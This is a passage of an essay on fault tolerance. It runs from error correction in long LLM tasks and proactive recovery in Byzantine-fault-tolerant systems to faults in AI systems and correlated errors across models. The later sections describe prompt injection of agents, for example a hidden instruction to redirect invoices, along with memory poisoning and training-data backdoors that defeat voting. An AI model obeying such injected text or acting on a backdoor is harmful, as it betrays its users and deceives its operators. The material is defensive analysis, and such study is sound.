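A language model that gets 99% of steps right has practically no chance of getting a million right in a row. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, applied error correction to this problem. Their test was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, handles each move as follows:

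1. It asks the model for one move only. The prompt contains the overall strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model must answer with the next move and the resulting position.
2. It discards answers that are longer than 750 tokens (word fragments) or in the wrong format.
3. It keeps asking until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other, then passes the resulting position to the next step.

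Let *p* be the probability that a vote is right, and assume that all wrong votes go to the same rival answer, which is the worst case. The right answer then wins with probability *p*^*k*/(*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*). For a task of *s* steps,

probability of no errors = (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)^(−*s*).

With *p* = 99%, a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of solving the whole puzzle, and a lead of four gives 98.9%. Solving *s* steps with a lead of *k* takes about *sk*/(2*p* − 1) model calls on average, or 4.3 million for a lead of four. The required lead grows with log *s*, so the overhead is logarithmic, as it is for circuits. Ordinary software counts the votes and almost never errs, so there is no equivalent of von Neumann's unreliable last gate.

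The method depends on small steps. If each call must produce *m* moves, two answers match only if all *m* moves do, and the cost grows roughly as *p*^(−*m*). At *p* = 99%, asking for 100 moves per call doubles the total cost, and asking for 1,000 multiplies it by about 17,000.

Meyerson and colleagues estimated error rates on a sample of moves and chose GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, with a required lead of three votes. It solved the puzzle without an error. Most moves needed three votes or a few more, though one took 18 rounds.

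The errors were largely independent. In two test runs on the same 10,000 positions, the model got no position wrong both times. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independence would predict. Discarding badly formatted and overlong answers made these shared errors less common. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones.

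Voting makes matters worse when a model is more likely to give one particular wrong answer than the right one. If *p* is 40% and all the other votes go to that wrong answer, the right answer is the first to lead by three votes only 23% of the time. In *Beyond Exponential Decay*, Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) distinguish slips of reasoning, which vary from sample to sample, from gaps in knowledge, which produce the same mistake every time. Voting helps only with the slips. They acknowledge that they cannot tell in advance which kind a task will produce. Using different models may help, but only if their errors differ.

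The puzzle also suits the method unusually well. Every prompt contained a correct strategy, each move has one right answer, and a short program could solve it. Meyerson and colleagues chose it to test whether models can carry out a plan, and they mostly defer tasks in which the model must also devise the plan.

### Faulty neurons inside a network

An artificial neural network is a circuit of many small parts, but its outputs are numbers, so a fault can shift a result slightly without making it wrong. In *When Neurons Fail* (2017), El Mhamdi and Guerraoui derived limits on how far faulty neurons can shift a network's output. The limits depend on the network's weights, the steepness of each neuron's response and the number of layers a disturbance passes through.

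Suppose an output is the weighted sum of 1,000 neurons, each with a value between 0 and 1 and a weight of at most 0.001. Ten faulty neurons can change the output by at most 0.01, whatever values they send and whichever ten they are. If one neuron has a weight of 0.5, it can change the output by 0.5. Many modern networks use neurons whose values have no upper limit, so a single fault can change the output without limit unless the designer caps the values. Earlier layers are harder to protect because every later layer can amplify a disturbance.

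Hardware designers can also reduce noise by using more energy. *Energy-Reliability Limits in Nanoscale Feedforward Neural Networks and Formulas* (2016) considers gates whose noise depends on the energy supplied to them and derives bounds on the total energy a reliable computation needs.

### Errors that an adversary places

The noise thresholds assume that errors occur at random. Von Neumann called a constant, independent error rate unrealistic, since a part's reliability may depend on its inputs, its history and its surroundings. An adversary violates the assumption far more, because he can put all his errors where they do the most harm.

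The multiplexed version of the 2,500-tube computer has 105 million gates. If they all operate once at ε = 0.5%, about 525,000 err, and the design almost always tolerates the errors. But an adversary who chooses which gates err needs only about 1,000 errors to make the final bundle unreadable, because that is more than 7% of its 14,000 wires. In a circuit with a single output gate, one error is enough. The hierarchy of four-member groups had the same weakness.

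Some circuits can survive faults chosen by an adversary if the designer can limit what a faulty gate does. *On the Design of Reliable Boolean Circuits That Contain Partially Unreliable Gates* studies gates that fail by short-circuiting, or passing on one of their inputs unchanged. For a function that depends on all its inputs, a circuit that tolerates any *k* such faults needs at least on the order of *k* log *k*/log log *k* gates. Formulas of polynomial size can be built to tolerate short circuits in just under a tenth of the gates on every path from input to output. These guarantees don't cover Byzantine gates, which can output anything.

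Step-by-step voting is vulnerable in the same way. MAKER passes a position from one step to the next, and an attacker who can insert text into it has a million steps to target. If the text consistently misleads the model at even one step, the wrong answer wins that vote and every later step starts from an incorrect position.

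## What if faults spread or accumulate over time?

A system designed for *f* faults has to stay within that limit for as long as it runs. Suppose an attacker compromises each sound component with probability 1% a day, and nobody repairs the damage. A component is still sound after *t* days with probability 0.99^*t*, which falls to two-thirds when

*t* = ln(3/2) / ln(1/0.99) ≈ 40 days.

By then a third of the components are compromised on average, which is too many for most of the protocols described so far. Adding components doesn't delay this, because the compromised share grows just as fast in a larger system.

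Now suppose the operators restore every component to a sound state once a week. The expected share of compromised components is highest just before each restoration, at 1 − 0.99⁷, or 6.8%.

A small system can still exceed its fault limit. Four components tolerate one fault, and the chance that two or more are compromised in the same week is 2.5%, or about 74% over a year. Daily refreshes reduce the yearly figure to 19%. With 100 components, which tolerate 33 faults, the chance of exceeding the limit in any one week is below one in ten trillion, as long as the break-ins are independent. Refreshing seven times as often cuts the yearly risk by a factor of roughly 7^*f* when break-ins are rare, so it helps much more in a system that tolerates several faults than in one that tolerates only one.

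### An attacker who moves

Ostrovsky and Yung (1991), in *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks*, introduced the *mobile adversary*, an attacker who can control only a fixed fraction of the machines at once but can move to other machines between rounds, so he may eventually control every machine. When he leaves a machine, it restarts from read-only memory with fresh random numbers. Without fresh random numbers, he could predict everything the restarted machine would do.

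Ostrovsky and Yung assume that operators find and restart infected machines as fast as the adversary infects new ones, since otherwise the adversary would eventually control them all. They prove that the machines can then keep a shared database correct and secret indefinitely, as long as the adversary controls a small enough fraction of them. To do this, the machines must exchange messages constantly, even when they have no other work.

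The machines must also erase old data. Suppose ten machines each store one piece of a secret key, and any four pieces reveal it. An adversary who controls only one machine at a time can copy the piece from each and have the key after visiting four. Restarting the machines doesn't help, because the adversary already has the pieces.

### Making stolen shares expire

*Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) gives a practical way to replace the pieces of a secret without changing the secret itself. It builds on Shamir's secret sharing, which hides a secret as the value of a polynomial at zero.

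Suppose the secret is 42 and any two of three servers should be able to recover it. A dealer picks a random line whose value at *x* = 0 is 42, say 42 + 5*x*, and gives the servers its values at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 47, 52 and 57. Two points determine a line, so any two servers can calculate its value at zero. In practice, the dealer and servers use remainders after division by a large prime, so that one share reveals nothing about the secret.

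To renew the shares, the servers add a random line that is zero at *x* = 0:

1. Each server picks its own line, say 2*x*, 5*x* and *x*, and privately sends each of the others the value at that server's position.
2. Each server adds all three values to its share. The lines sum to 8*x*, so the shares become 55, 68 and 81.
3. Each server erases its old share and the values it received.

The new shares lie on the line 42 + 13*x*, so the secret is still 42. Suppose an attacker stole 47 from server 1 before the renewal and 68 from server 2 after it. The line through those two points gives 26 at zero instead of 42, so he needs two shares from the same period. Herzberg and colleagues give the example of a secret that must last five years. Weekly renewal reduces the time the attacker has for the necessary break-ins from five years to one week.

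A dishonest server could try to change the secret to 45 by contributing 3 + 2*x* instead of 2*x*. To prevent this, each server publishes its coefficients in a disguised form that lets the others check the values they received. The check includes no constant term, so it fails if the server used a non-zero one. If a server complains about a value, the sender can reveal it, and everyone can see which of the two is lying.

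A server that has lost its share needs another way to get it back. If the others sent it their shares, it would learn the secret. Suppose server 3 has lost its share, 81. Servers 1 and 2 jointly choose a random line that is zero at *x* = 3, such as 6(*x* − 3), and add it to their shares. They send server 3 the results, 43 and 62. The line through these points is 81 at *x* = 3 but 24 at *x* = 0, so server 3 recovers its share and learns nothing about the secret.

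The scheme works if the attacker compromises fewer than half of the servers in each period. A server compromised during a renewal counts towards that limit in both the period before and the period after. Herzberg and colleagues also assume synchronised clocks and a broadcast channel, and they note that the same approach can protect a shared signing key.

### Recovering a replica that seems healthy

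Castro and Liskov (2000), in *Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System*, applied the idea to a whole replicated service by extending PBFT. A journal version, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery*, followed in 2002. An attacker can let a compromised replica behave perfectly until he holds enough of them, so waiting for signs of trouble isn't safe. Every replica therefore recovers on a schedule:

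1. A hardware timer interrupts the replica and hands control to a small monitor program in read-only memory.
2. The replica saves its data, reboots with clean code and reloads the data.
3. It sends out new session keys. A secure chip signs them with a private key that never leaves the chip. The other replicas stop accepting messages made with the old keys, so an attacker who copied those can no longer impersonate the replica.
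4. It sends a recovery request through the normal protocol and waits for 2*f* + 1 replies, from which it calculates how far its recovery has to reach.
5. It checks its data against the other replicas' and replaces anything corrupt or out of date.

For the last step, the replicas divide their data into pages of 4 kilobytes and arrange fingerprints of the pages in a tree. If a fingerprint matches the correct one, everything below it is correct, so the recovering replica follows only the mismatches down to the damaged pages and fetches those. It can get each page from a single other replica, because it already has the correct fingerprint to check the page against.

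The replica keeps taking part in the protocol while it recovers, because it may never have been faulty and the others may need it to make progress.

The guarantee now holds if at most *f* replicas become faulty within a *window of vulnerability*, however many do so over the system's life. The window is the longest time from a replica's failure to its recovery, plus twice the interval between key changes. In tests with four replicas and a one-gigabyte file system, a recovery took up to 144 seconds, most of it spent checking the data. Castro and Liskov started a recovery of each replica every 10 minutes and changed keys every 15 seconds, which gave a window of 10.5 minutes.

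| File system | Reboot time | Window of vulnerability | Slowdown from recovery |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 GB | 30 s | 10.5 min | 2% |
| 205 MB | 30 s | 4 min | 16% |
| 205 MB | 1 s | 1.5 min | 27% |

The tests simulated the reboots, the timer and the secure chip in software. The windows would also be longer if an attacker had corrupted a replica's data, since the replica would have to fetch more of it.

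An attacker can lengthen the window by flooding the network while a replica recovers. The other replicas can time the recovery and alert an administrator, but no protocol can keep the window short if messages may be arbitrarily late. Sousa, Bessani and colleagues (2010), in *Highly Available Intrusion-Tolerant Services with Proactive-Reactive Recovery*, note that a compromised replica could also postpone its own recovery by slowing its clock. They therefore have small trusted devices, with reliable clocks and a separate network, schedule the recoveries. The rest of the system can run without timing guarantees.

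### Extra replicas to cover for recovering ones

If one of four replicas is faulty and another is rebooting, only two are left. PBFT needs three to make a decision, so the service stops until the reboot finishes. Platania, Obenshain and colleagues (2014), in *Towards a Practical Survivable Intrusion Tolerant Replication System*, estimate that such delays could last hours in a system with a large amount of data.

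To avoid them, a system that recovers up to *k* replicas at once needs 3*f* + 2*k* + 1 in total. Let *q* be the size of a quorum. Two conditions must hold:

- The remaining replicas must be able to form a quorum when *f* faulty ones stay silent and *k* are recovering, so *q* is at most *n* − *f* − *k*.
- Any two quorums must share at least *f* + 1 replicas, so that one of them is honest. Two quorums share at least 2*q* − *n*, so this must be *f* + 1 or more.

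Substituting the largest possible *q* into the second condition gives *n* − 2*f* − 2*k* ≥ *f* + 1, or *n* ≥ 3*f* + 2*k* + 1. Handling one fault and one recovery at a time therefore requires six replicas and quorums of four. Counting the recovering replica as another Byzantine fault would require seven replicas. Six are enough because a recovering replica may be unavailable but doesn't send false messages.

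Recovering more replicas at once shortens the cycle. If each recovery takes 2.5 minutes, six replicas recovering one at a time need 15 minutes for a full cycle, while eight replicas recovering in pairs need 10 minutes.

Sousa and colleagues also let replicas trigger a recovery when they notice misbehaviour. If *f* + 1 replicas report proof that another is faulty, at least one of the reports comes from a sound replica, and the trusted devices restart the accused replica immediately. If *f* + 1 merely suspect it, perhaps because it is slow, the accused replica waits for a reserved slot in the schedule. This prevents mistaken suspicions from taking too many sound replicas offline at once. With *f* = *k* = 1, the reserved slots double the length of the cycle, so a full cycle of six replicas would take 30 minutes instead of 15. The longer cycle gives a hidden attacker more time, though one who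 causes visible trouble has less because the replica is restarted early.

### What does a recovered component know about itself?

Theorists have studied a harder version of the problem, in which the attacker can move *f* intruders to new components in every round of a synchronous protocol. At any moment, *f* components are compromised, and up to *f* more are ones the intruders have just left. These run the correct program again, but with whatever data the intruder left in memory.

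Bonomi, Del Pozzo and colleagues (2016), in *Approximate Agreement under Mobile Byzantine Faults*, show that the number of components needed depends on what the recovered ones do. They study agreement on numbers to within a small tolerance, using algorithms that repeatedly discard extreme values and average the rest. An earlier result for such algorithms requires

*n* > 3*a* + 2*s* + *b*,

where *a* components may tell different observers different things, *s* may be wrong but tell everyone the same thing, and *b* are visibly faulty, for example silent. The *f* compromised components always belong to *a*. A recovered component that knows it has just recovered can stay silent for a round, so it adds only one to the requirement. One that doesn't know will send a possibly corrupt value to everyone, which adds two. If the intruder can also leave behind a queue of conflicting messages for it to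 send, it adds three.

| Situation after the intruder leaves | Requirement | Minimum for *f* = 10 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Intruders can move only along with messages, and the component knows it has recovered | *n* > 3*f* | 31 |
| The component knows and stays silent for a round | *n* > 4*f* | 41 |
| It doesn't know, and sends everyone the same value | *n* > 5*f* | 51 |
| It doesn't know, and sends messages the intruder prepared | *n* > 6*f* | 61 |

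Letting components remember more can reduce these numbers. The algorithms behind the table carry only a single value from round to round, while *An Improved Approximate Consensus Algorithm in the Presence of Mobile Faults* (2017) lets components keep and send other information too. When components know they have recovered, its algorithm needs only 7*f*/2 + 1 of them (rounded up), or 36 for ten faults. *Tight Mobile Byzantine Tolerant Atomic Storage* (2015) proves that shared storage is impossible with 3*f* or fewer servers if recovered servers know they have recovered, and with 4*f* or fewer if they don't.

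Some tasks are impossible with any number of components unless the components have better information. *Reliable Broadcast despite Mobile Byzantine Faults* (Bonomi, Farina and Tixeuil, 2023) proves that reliable broadcast is impossible even in one of the mildest earlier models. The paper solves a version of the problem by assuming that each component learns when the intruder arrived as well as when he left. Knowing both times, a component can tell which part of its own history to distrust.

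These bounds are pessimistic for most real systems, since a protocol round may last milliseconds while a break-in may last hours or weeks. Castro and Liskov need only 3*f* + 1 replicas because they count a replica as faulty until it has fully recovered, and assume that at most *f* replicas are faulty within one window.

### Closing the hole the attacker used

Refreshing a replica helps little if the attacker can immediately break in again. Suppose his exploit takes one minute and each replica is refreshed every ten minutes. Each replica is then compromised about 90% of the time. If the same exploit works on all of them, he almost always controls more than a third.

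If the replicas run different software, an attacker needs *f* + 1 exploits, and a long-lived system gives him time to develop them. Platania and colleagues therefore also change each replica's software every time it recovers. The replica boots from a read-only disc that holds a clean operating system, the replication program in an intermediate form, and a special compiler. The compiler uses a new random number to rearrange the program's layout in memory and substitute equivalent instructions. The new version does the same job, but an exploit that relied on the old layout will probably fail. Using different operating systems adds some variety too, though there are only a few to choose from.

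Platania and colleagues calculate that their system could survive for 30 years with 95% confidence, even if each refresh has to transfer a terabyte of data. Their model takes the strength of a single replica as an input, and nobody can measure that strength against future attackers.

The disc is itself a weak point. If someone tampers with the master copy, each recovery installs the fault on another replica, and a full cycle compromises them all. An old copy also brings back flaws that administrators had already patched. They therefore have to replace the disc from time to time, and each replacement is an opportunity for tampering.

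Rearranging the code doesn't remove flaws in what the program is designed to do. Platania and colleagues give the example of SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the program carries them out, whichever variant is running.

### Restarting an AI agent

An AI agent built on a language model can be corrupted in three places. Its *context* is the text it is currently working from, such as its instructions, the conversation and the documents it has read. It may also keep *memory files*, which are notes it saves and rereads in later sessions. Its *weights* are the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds to text. Restarting the agent clears the context but leaves the memory files and weights unchanged.

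Suppose an agent reads a web page with a hidden instruction to send all invoices to a new address. A restart removes the instruction if it is only in the agent's context, but if the agent has saved the new address as a fact about the customer, every later session starts with the false address. This is called *memory poisoning*. If, for illustration, 1% of agents pick up a malicious instruction each day and one in ten of those save it, then without restarts a third of the agents carry one in their context or memory after about 40 days. Daily restarts clear the contexts but don't slow the poisoning of memory, which still reaches a third of the agents after about 405 days. If the agents share one memory, a single false note can reach them all on the first day.

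Errors can accumulate in the same way without an attacker, through gradual drift. An agent that repeatedly summarises its own notes may drop a qualification in one summary and treat a guess as a fact in the next. Restarting the agent from its latest summary preserves the error.

Castro and Liskov's fingerprints wouldn't find such a note. They work because sound replicas of a deterministic program hold identical data, but two sound agents will usually write different notes about the same work. The operators could instead restore the memory from an earlier snapshot, but only if they know when the false note was added. Bonomi, Farina and Tixeuil's components needed the same information about their intruders. Recording the source and date of every note would let the operators delete everything that came from the malicious page and keep the rest.

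Weights are easier to check, since every copy of a model should have exactly the same ones and a fingerprint will reveal any change. But reloading them doesn't remove a weakness that was there from the start, such as one caused by poisoned training data, or change how the model responds to a malicious web page. In this respect, a hidden instruction resembles SQL injection more than an exploit that depends on memory layout. A page that misled the agent before a restart can mislead it again afterward, along with every other copy of the model that reads the page. Switching to a different model at each refresh might help, if the same text doesn't mislead them all.

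Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) considers regular resets for emulations, a more speculative kind of AI consisting of detailed software copies of human brains. Emulations could learn and change their loyalties as people do. A group of copies could regularly return to a saved state that someone had tested and found trustworthy, so each copy would have little time to drift. The copies would lose whatever they had learned since that state was saved, and any disloyalty the tests had missed would return with every reset.

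## What faults occur in AI systems, and are they independent?

A large AI system can fail at several levels. A chip can miscompute, and a model can learn something harmful from its training data. An agent can obey an instruction that an attacker has hidden in its input, or drift from its intended behavior without any attack. A designer needs to know whether each fault can cause equivocation and how many components it affects at once.

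### Chips that miscompute without warning

When hardware fails, the machine usually stops or reports an error. In *silent data corruption*, a chip instead produces a wrong result and keeps running normally. Meta's *Mitigating the effects of silent data corruption at scale* (2021) describes how such errors in a processor led to missing rows in a database. Google engineers described similar chips the same year.

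A common cause of faults is a manufacturing defect that the factory's tests missed. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) estimates from Google's data centres that about 5,000 chips in a million have such defects, at least ten times the industry's target, and that about 1,000 of those corrupt data silently. Meta (2025) also gives a rate of about one device in a thousand for silent corruption. Testing before use catches few of the defects. For one widely used type of Google server, it found only 12% of the machines that turned out to be defective, partly because some chips degrade after they enter service.

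Errors tend to recur in the same chips. Among machine-learning chips that Google knew to be defective, the median rate was 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours, or one every 45 days. If 100 chips in a cluster of 100,000 err at this rate, the cluster produces a wrong output about every 11 hours. This pattern is closer to a fixed set of *f* faulty components than to von Neumann's noise, which affects every component equally.

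In large-scale training, each chip usually calculates a *gradient*, the change to make to the model's weights based on its share of the data, and the chips combine their gradients at every step. Meta warns that the other chips accept a corrupted gradient as correct. Its 2024 report on Llama 3 attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training to silent corruption. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a more recent training job on about 32,000 chips and attributes 37 unexpected interruptions, 5.5% of the total, to numerical problems or silent corruption. Both counts include only the errors that somebody noticed. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Google's Gemini team that silent corruption could affect training every week or two. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026) reports that silent corruption was among the new failures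 when Meta added AMD chips to its fleet.

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues trained models on machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn as defective. Most of the errors were small, but they could still give a model different weights from one trained on healthy machines. Some caused sudden jumps in the *loss*, the measure of error that training is meant to reduce.

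The loss doesn't reveal every harmful error. Xia and colleagues injected faults into two small language models. Many faults changed the loss sharply, but their effects faded as training continued. Faults in the queries and keys, the numbers that determine which earlier words the model attends to, barely changed the loss at first but left the largest difference at the end. Xia and colleagues therefore calculate the queries and keys twice and compare the results. This catches a temporary error, but a chip with a permanent defect may produce the same error both times.

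Engineers also can't assume that an error flips only one bit. In the simulations reported in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), most of the errors that flipped bits flipped more than one.

A defective chip can also equivocate by accident. Chips training a model together often combine their gradients by passing partial sums around a ring and then sending the total around again. If one chip corrupts the total before passing it on, the chips after it receive a different total from the chips before it, and their copies of the model no longer match.

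### Poisoned models and misled agents

In *data poisoning*, an attacker plants documents that he expects a developer to collect for training. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2025 that about 250 such documents were enough to give a model a *backdoor*, a hidden response to a particular phrase. The number was roughly the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the larger trained on more than 20 times as much data. This suggests that an attacker doesn't need to control a fixed percentage of the data. However, the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the researchers didn't establish whether the result holds for much larger models or more harmful behaviour. Every copy of a poisoned model has the same backdoor.

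*Prompt injection* is the hidden-instruction attack described in the previous section. How many agents it affects depends on where the attacker puts the text. An email to one agent reaches only that agent, while a popular web page may reach them all. The attacker can also instruct an agent to report different things to different agents.

Like the broken altitude sensor, a website can equivocate by showing different pages to different agents. Byzantine broadcast would make all the agents use the same page, but if that page contained a malicious instruction, the protocol would deliver it to every agent.

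| Fault | Components it affects | Can it cause equivocation? |
|---|---|---|
| Defect in one chip | One copy of the model in use; every copy if the error enters training | Yes, by accident |
| Poisoned training data | Every copy of the model | Yes, if the backdoor makes the model do so |
| Injection through one agent's own input | One agent at first | Yes, if the instruction asks for it |
| Injection through a shared source | Every agent that reads the source and obeys it | Yes, if the instruction asks for it |

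### When one cause exceeds the limit

The 3*f* + 1 bound doesn't depend on why components fail. A system of 3*f* + 1 components tolerates any *f* faults, even if they share a cause, but it has no guarantee once that cause affects more than *f* components. Suppose ten replicas run the same model, and the system tolerates three faults. If each replica has its own chips, defects in three chips will affect at most three replicas. A phrase that triggers a backdoor in the model will affect all ten, so the replicas count as one component for that kind of fault.

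The poisoned copies might still follow the agreement protocol correctly, in which case they would agree on a wrong answer. If the backdoor also makes them send conflicting votes, they might not agree at all.

Running different models helps only if no model runs on more than *f* replicas. If ten replicas run three models, at least four replicas must run the same one, and a flaw in it could make more than the tolerable three replicas faulty. Four models can be split across three, three, two and two replicas, which keeps a flaw in any one model within the limit. Any system with 3*f* + 1 replicas therefore needs at least four models, and the models must not share flaws.

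### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *N-version programming*, several teams write programs to the same specification, and the system takes a majority vote on their outputs. Voting removes most failures if the programs fail independently.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) describes the experiment. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities each wrote, without contact with the others, a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran the programs on a million random inputs and found that several failed on the same input far more often than independence would predict.

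One reason is that some inputs are difficult for every program. Suppose each of three programs fails on 1% of inputs. If the failures are independent, at least two programs fail on about 0.03% of inputs. But suppose the failures occur only on a difficult 2% of inputs, where each program independently has a 50% chance of failing. Then at least two programs fail on half of those inputs, or 1% of the total, so majority voting fails as often as a single program.

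Ron and colleagues repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. They combined five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the original entrance test of 200 cases. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. A common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points, when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. This mistake appeared in programs from different tools and in different languages.

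Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Most of the reduction came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for more than half of all the failures in the study. The gain was smaller when measured by the share with no failures, which was 68% for groups and 56% for single programs. No group failed more than 419 times, so voting limited the damage from the worst program, but it did not limit the damage from mistakes that many programs shared.

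Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on a wider range of tasks, using 224 programming-contest problems. Programs that passed three basic tests passed the full set 88% of the time, and groups of five passed it 91% of the time. That improvement was only 44% of what independent failures would have allowed. Failures overlapped even more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem permits. Manual checks showed that programs failing on different inputs often had the same underlying fault.

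### Do different models give the same wrong answers?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had answered incorrectly. Among 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement could occur without any connection between the models, because one wrong option may be more plausible than the others, but shared errors make a vote among models less reliable whatever their cause.

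More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger fraction of them in common.

A correct minority can win a vote if the wrong votes are scattered, but it can lose if many models choose the same wrong answer. Suppose six of fifteen models choose the right answer, and the other nine split evenly among three wrong ones. The right answer wins six to three. If eight of those nine instead choose the same wrong answer, that answer wins eight to six.

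Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues found nearly this degree of overlap in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). They gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions, and the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote often missed the right answer.

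The majority vote beat 11 of the 15 models and scored well above their average of 0.746, so Manrique and colleagues go too far in concluding that majority voting does not help. The vote lost to the best model partly because weak models had as many votes as strong ones. Correlated errors also lowered its score. If all 15 models had the average score and erred independently, a majority would be right about 98% of the time.

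The comparison with the best model also leaves out the purpose of fault tolerance. Someone who relies on Gemini alone gets the higher score but has no protection if an attacker has corrupted Gemini.

### How many independent voters is a group worth?

Suppose *N* voters are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The correlation is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err together. The share of voters who are wrong varies from question to question, and its variance is (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)/*N* times that of a single voter's error. For independent voters, the factor is 1/*N*. So the group's average is only as steady as that of a smaller number of independent voters:

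effective number = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ).

Fifteen voters with correlation ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 15/8, or fewer than two, independent voters. Adding more voters hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case.

| Correlation | 5 voters | 15 voters | 100 voters | Upper limit |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
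| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The 60% agreement that Kim and colleagues found is how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It is not a value of ρ, which also depends on how often both are wrong. The effective number doesn't give the chance of a wrong majority, and it can't be substituted for *n* in the 3*f* + 1 bound. An adversary who controls one shared cause can make ρ equal 1 on the inputs he chooses, even if the voters' errors are nearly independent on ordinary questions.

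Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, calculate the lowest error rate that correlated voters can reach on true-or-false questions. In their model, each voter has a score on each question and errs if it falls below a threshold. The score combines the difficulty of the question, which all voters share, with the voter's own luck. More voters average out the luck but not the difficulty. However many there are, the error rate stays above

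Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)/√ρ),

where α is each voter's accuracy, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ is now the correlation between the scores. If each voter is right 80% of the time, the minimum error is 11.7% at ρ = 0.5 and 0.4% at ρ = 0.1. Reducing the correlation can therefore achieve what adding voters cannot.

### Does mixing models help?

Models from different families share fewer mistakes. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that having the same developer raised two models' rate of agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and having the same basic architecture raised it by about 8. On Helm, having the same developer added only 2 points to a rate of about 60%, so most of the overlap remained even between models from different developers.

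The results for generated code are similar. When all five programs came from one model, voting achieved 24% of the improvement possible if their faults were independent, compared with 44% when they came from at least two models. Changing the programming language helped less, and changing the prompt hardly mattered. The least correlated pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 69%. But no combination was more reliable than the best model, GPT-OSS, which passed every test on 98% of problems by itself. The strongest pair did so on 97%. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models then available.

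Choosing the most accurate models can produce a group whose members fail together. In one example from Turkmen and colleagues, a group made up mostly of GPT models, with an average accuracy of 81%, got a medical question wrong, while a mixed group with an average of only 72% got it right. On two question-answering tests and one test of classifying film reviews, the researchers consistently did better by adding whichever model contributed the most new information than by picking the most accurate ones.

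Another approach examines the models' reasons instead of counting their answers. In *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) call it *confabulation consensus* when agents that share a bias outvote a correct minority. Their system finds the step at which the agents' arguments diverge and asks another language model which side has better support. When the majority was wrong but some agent was right, the system recovered the correct answer in 65% of cases on a school mathematics test and 82% on harder competition problems.

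But the auditor may share the majority's mistake. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models, because the judges marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given it themselves. A single auditor also decides the final answer, so an attacker who corrupts it doesn't need to corrupt any voters.

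## What if honest components give different answers?

Running different models makes shared errors less common, but honest replicas will then often disagree. State machine replication assumes that honest replicas always give the same output, so a replica whose output differs from the others' looks faulty. Honest replicas can disagree even when they all run the same language model.

### The same model, different text

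A language model writes text one token at a time, giving every possible next token a score at each step. At a *temperature* of zero it always picks the token with the highest score, so the same prompt should always produce the same text, but in practice the text can vary. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported 80 different texts from 1,000 runs of the model Qwen3-235B at temperature zero with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". Every run began with the same 102 tokens, then 992 runs said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

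The most common text appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random match less than 8% of the time. If three honest replicas each produced one of these texts, a client waiting for two matching replies would get them less than a quarter of the time.

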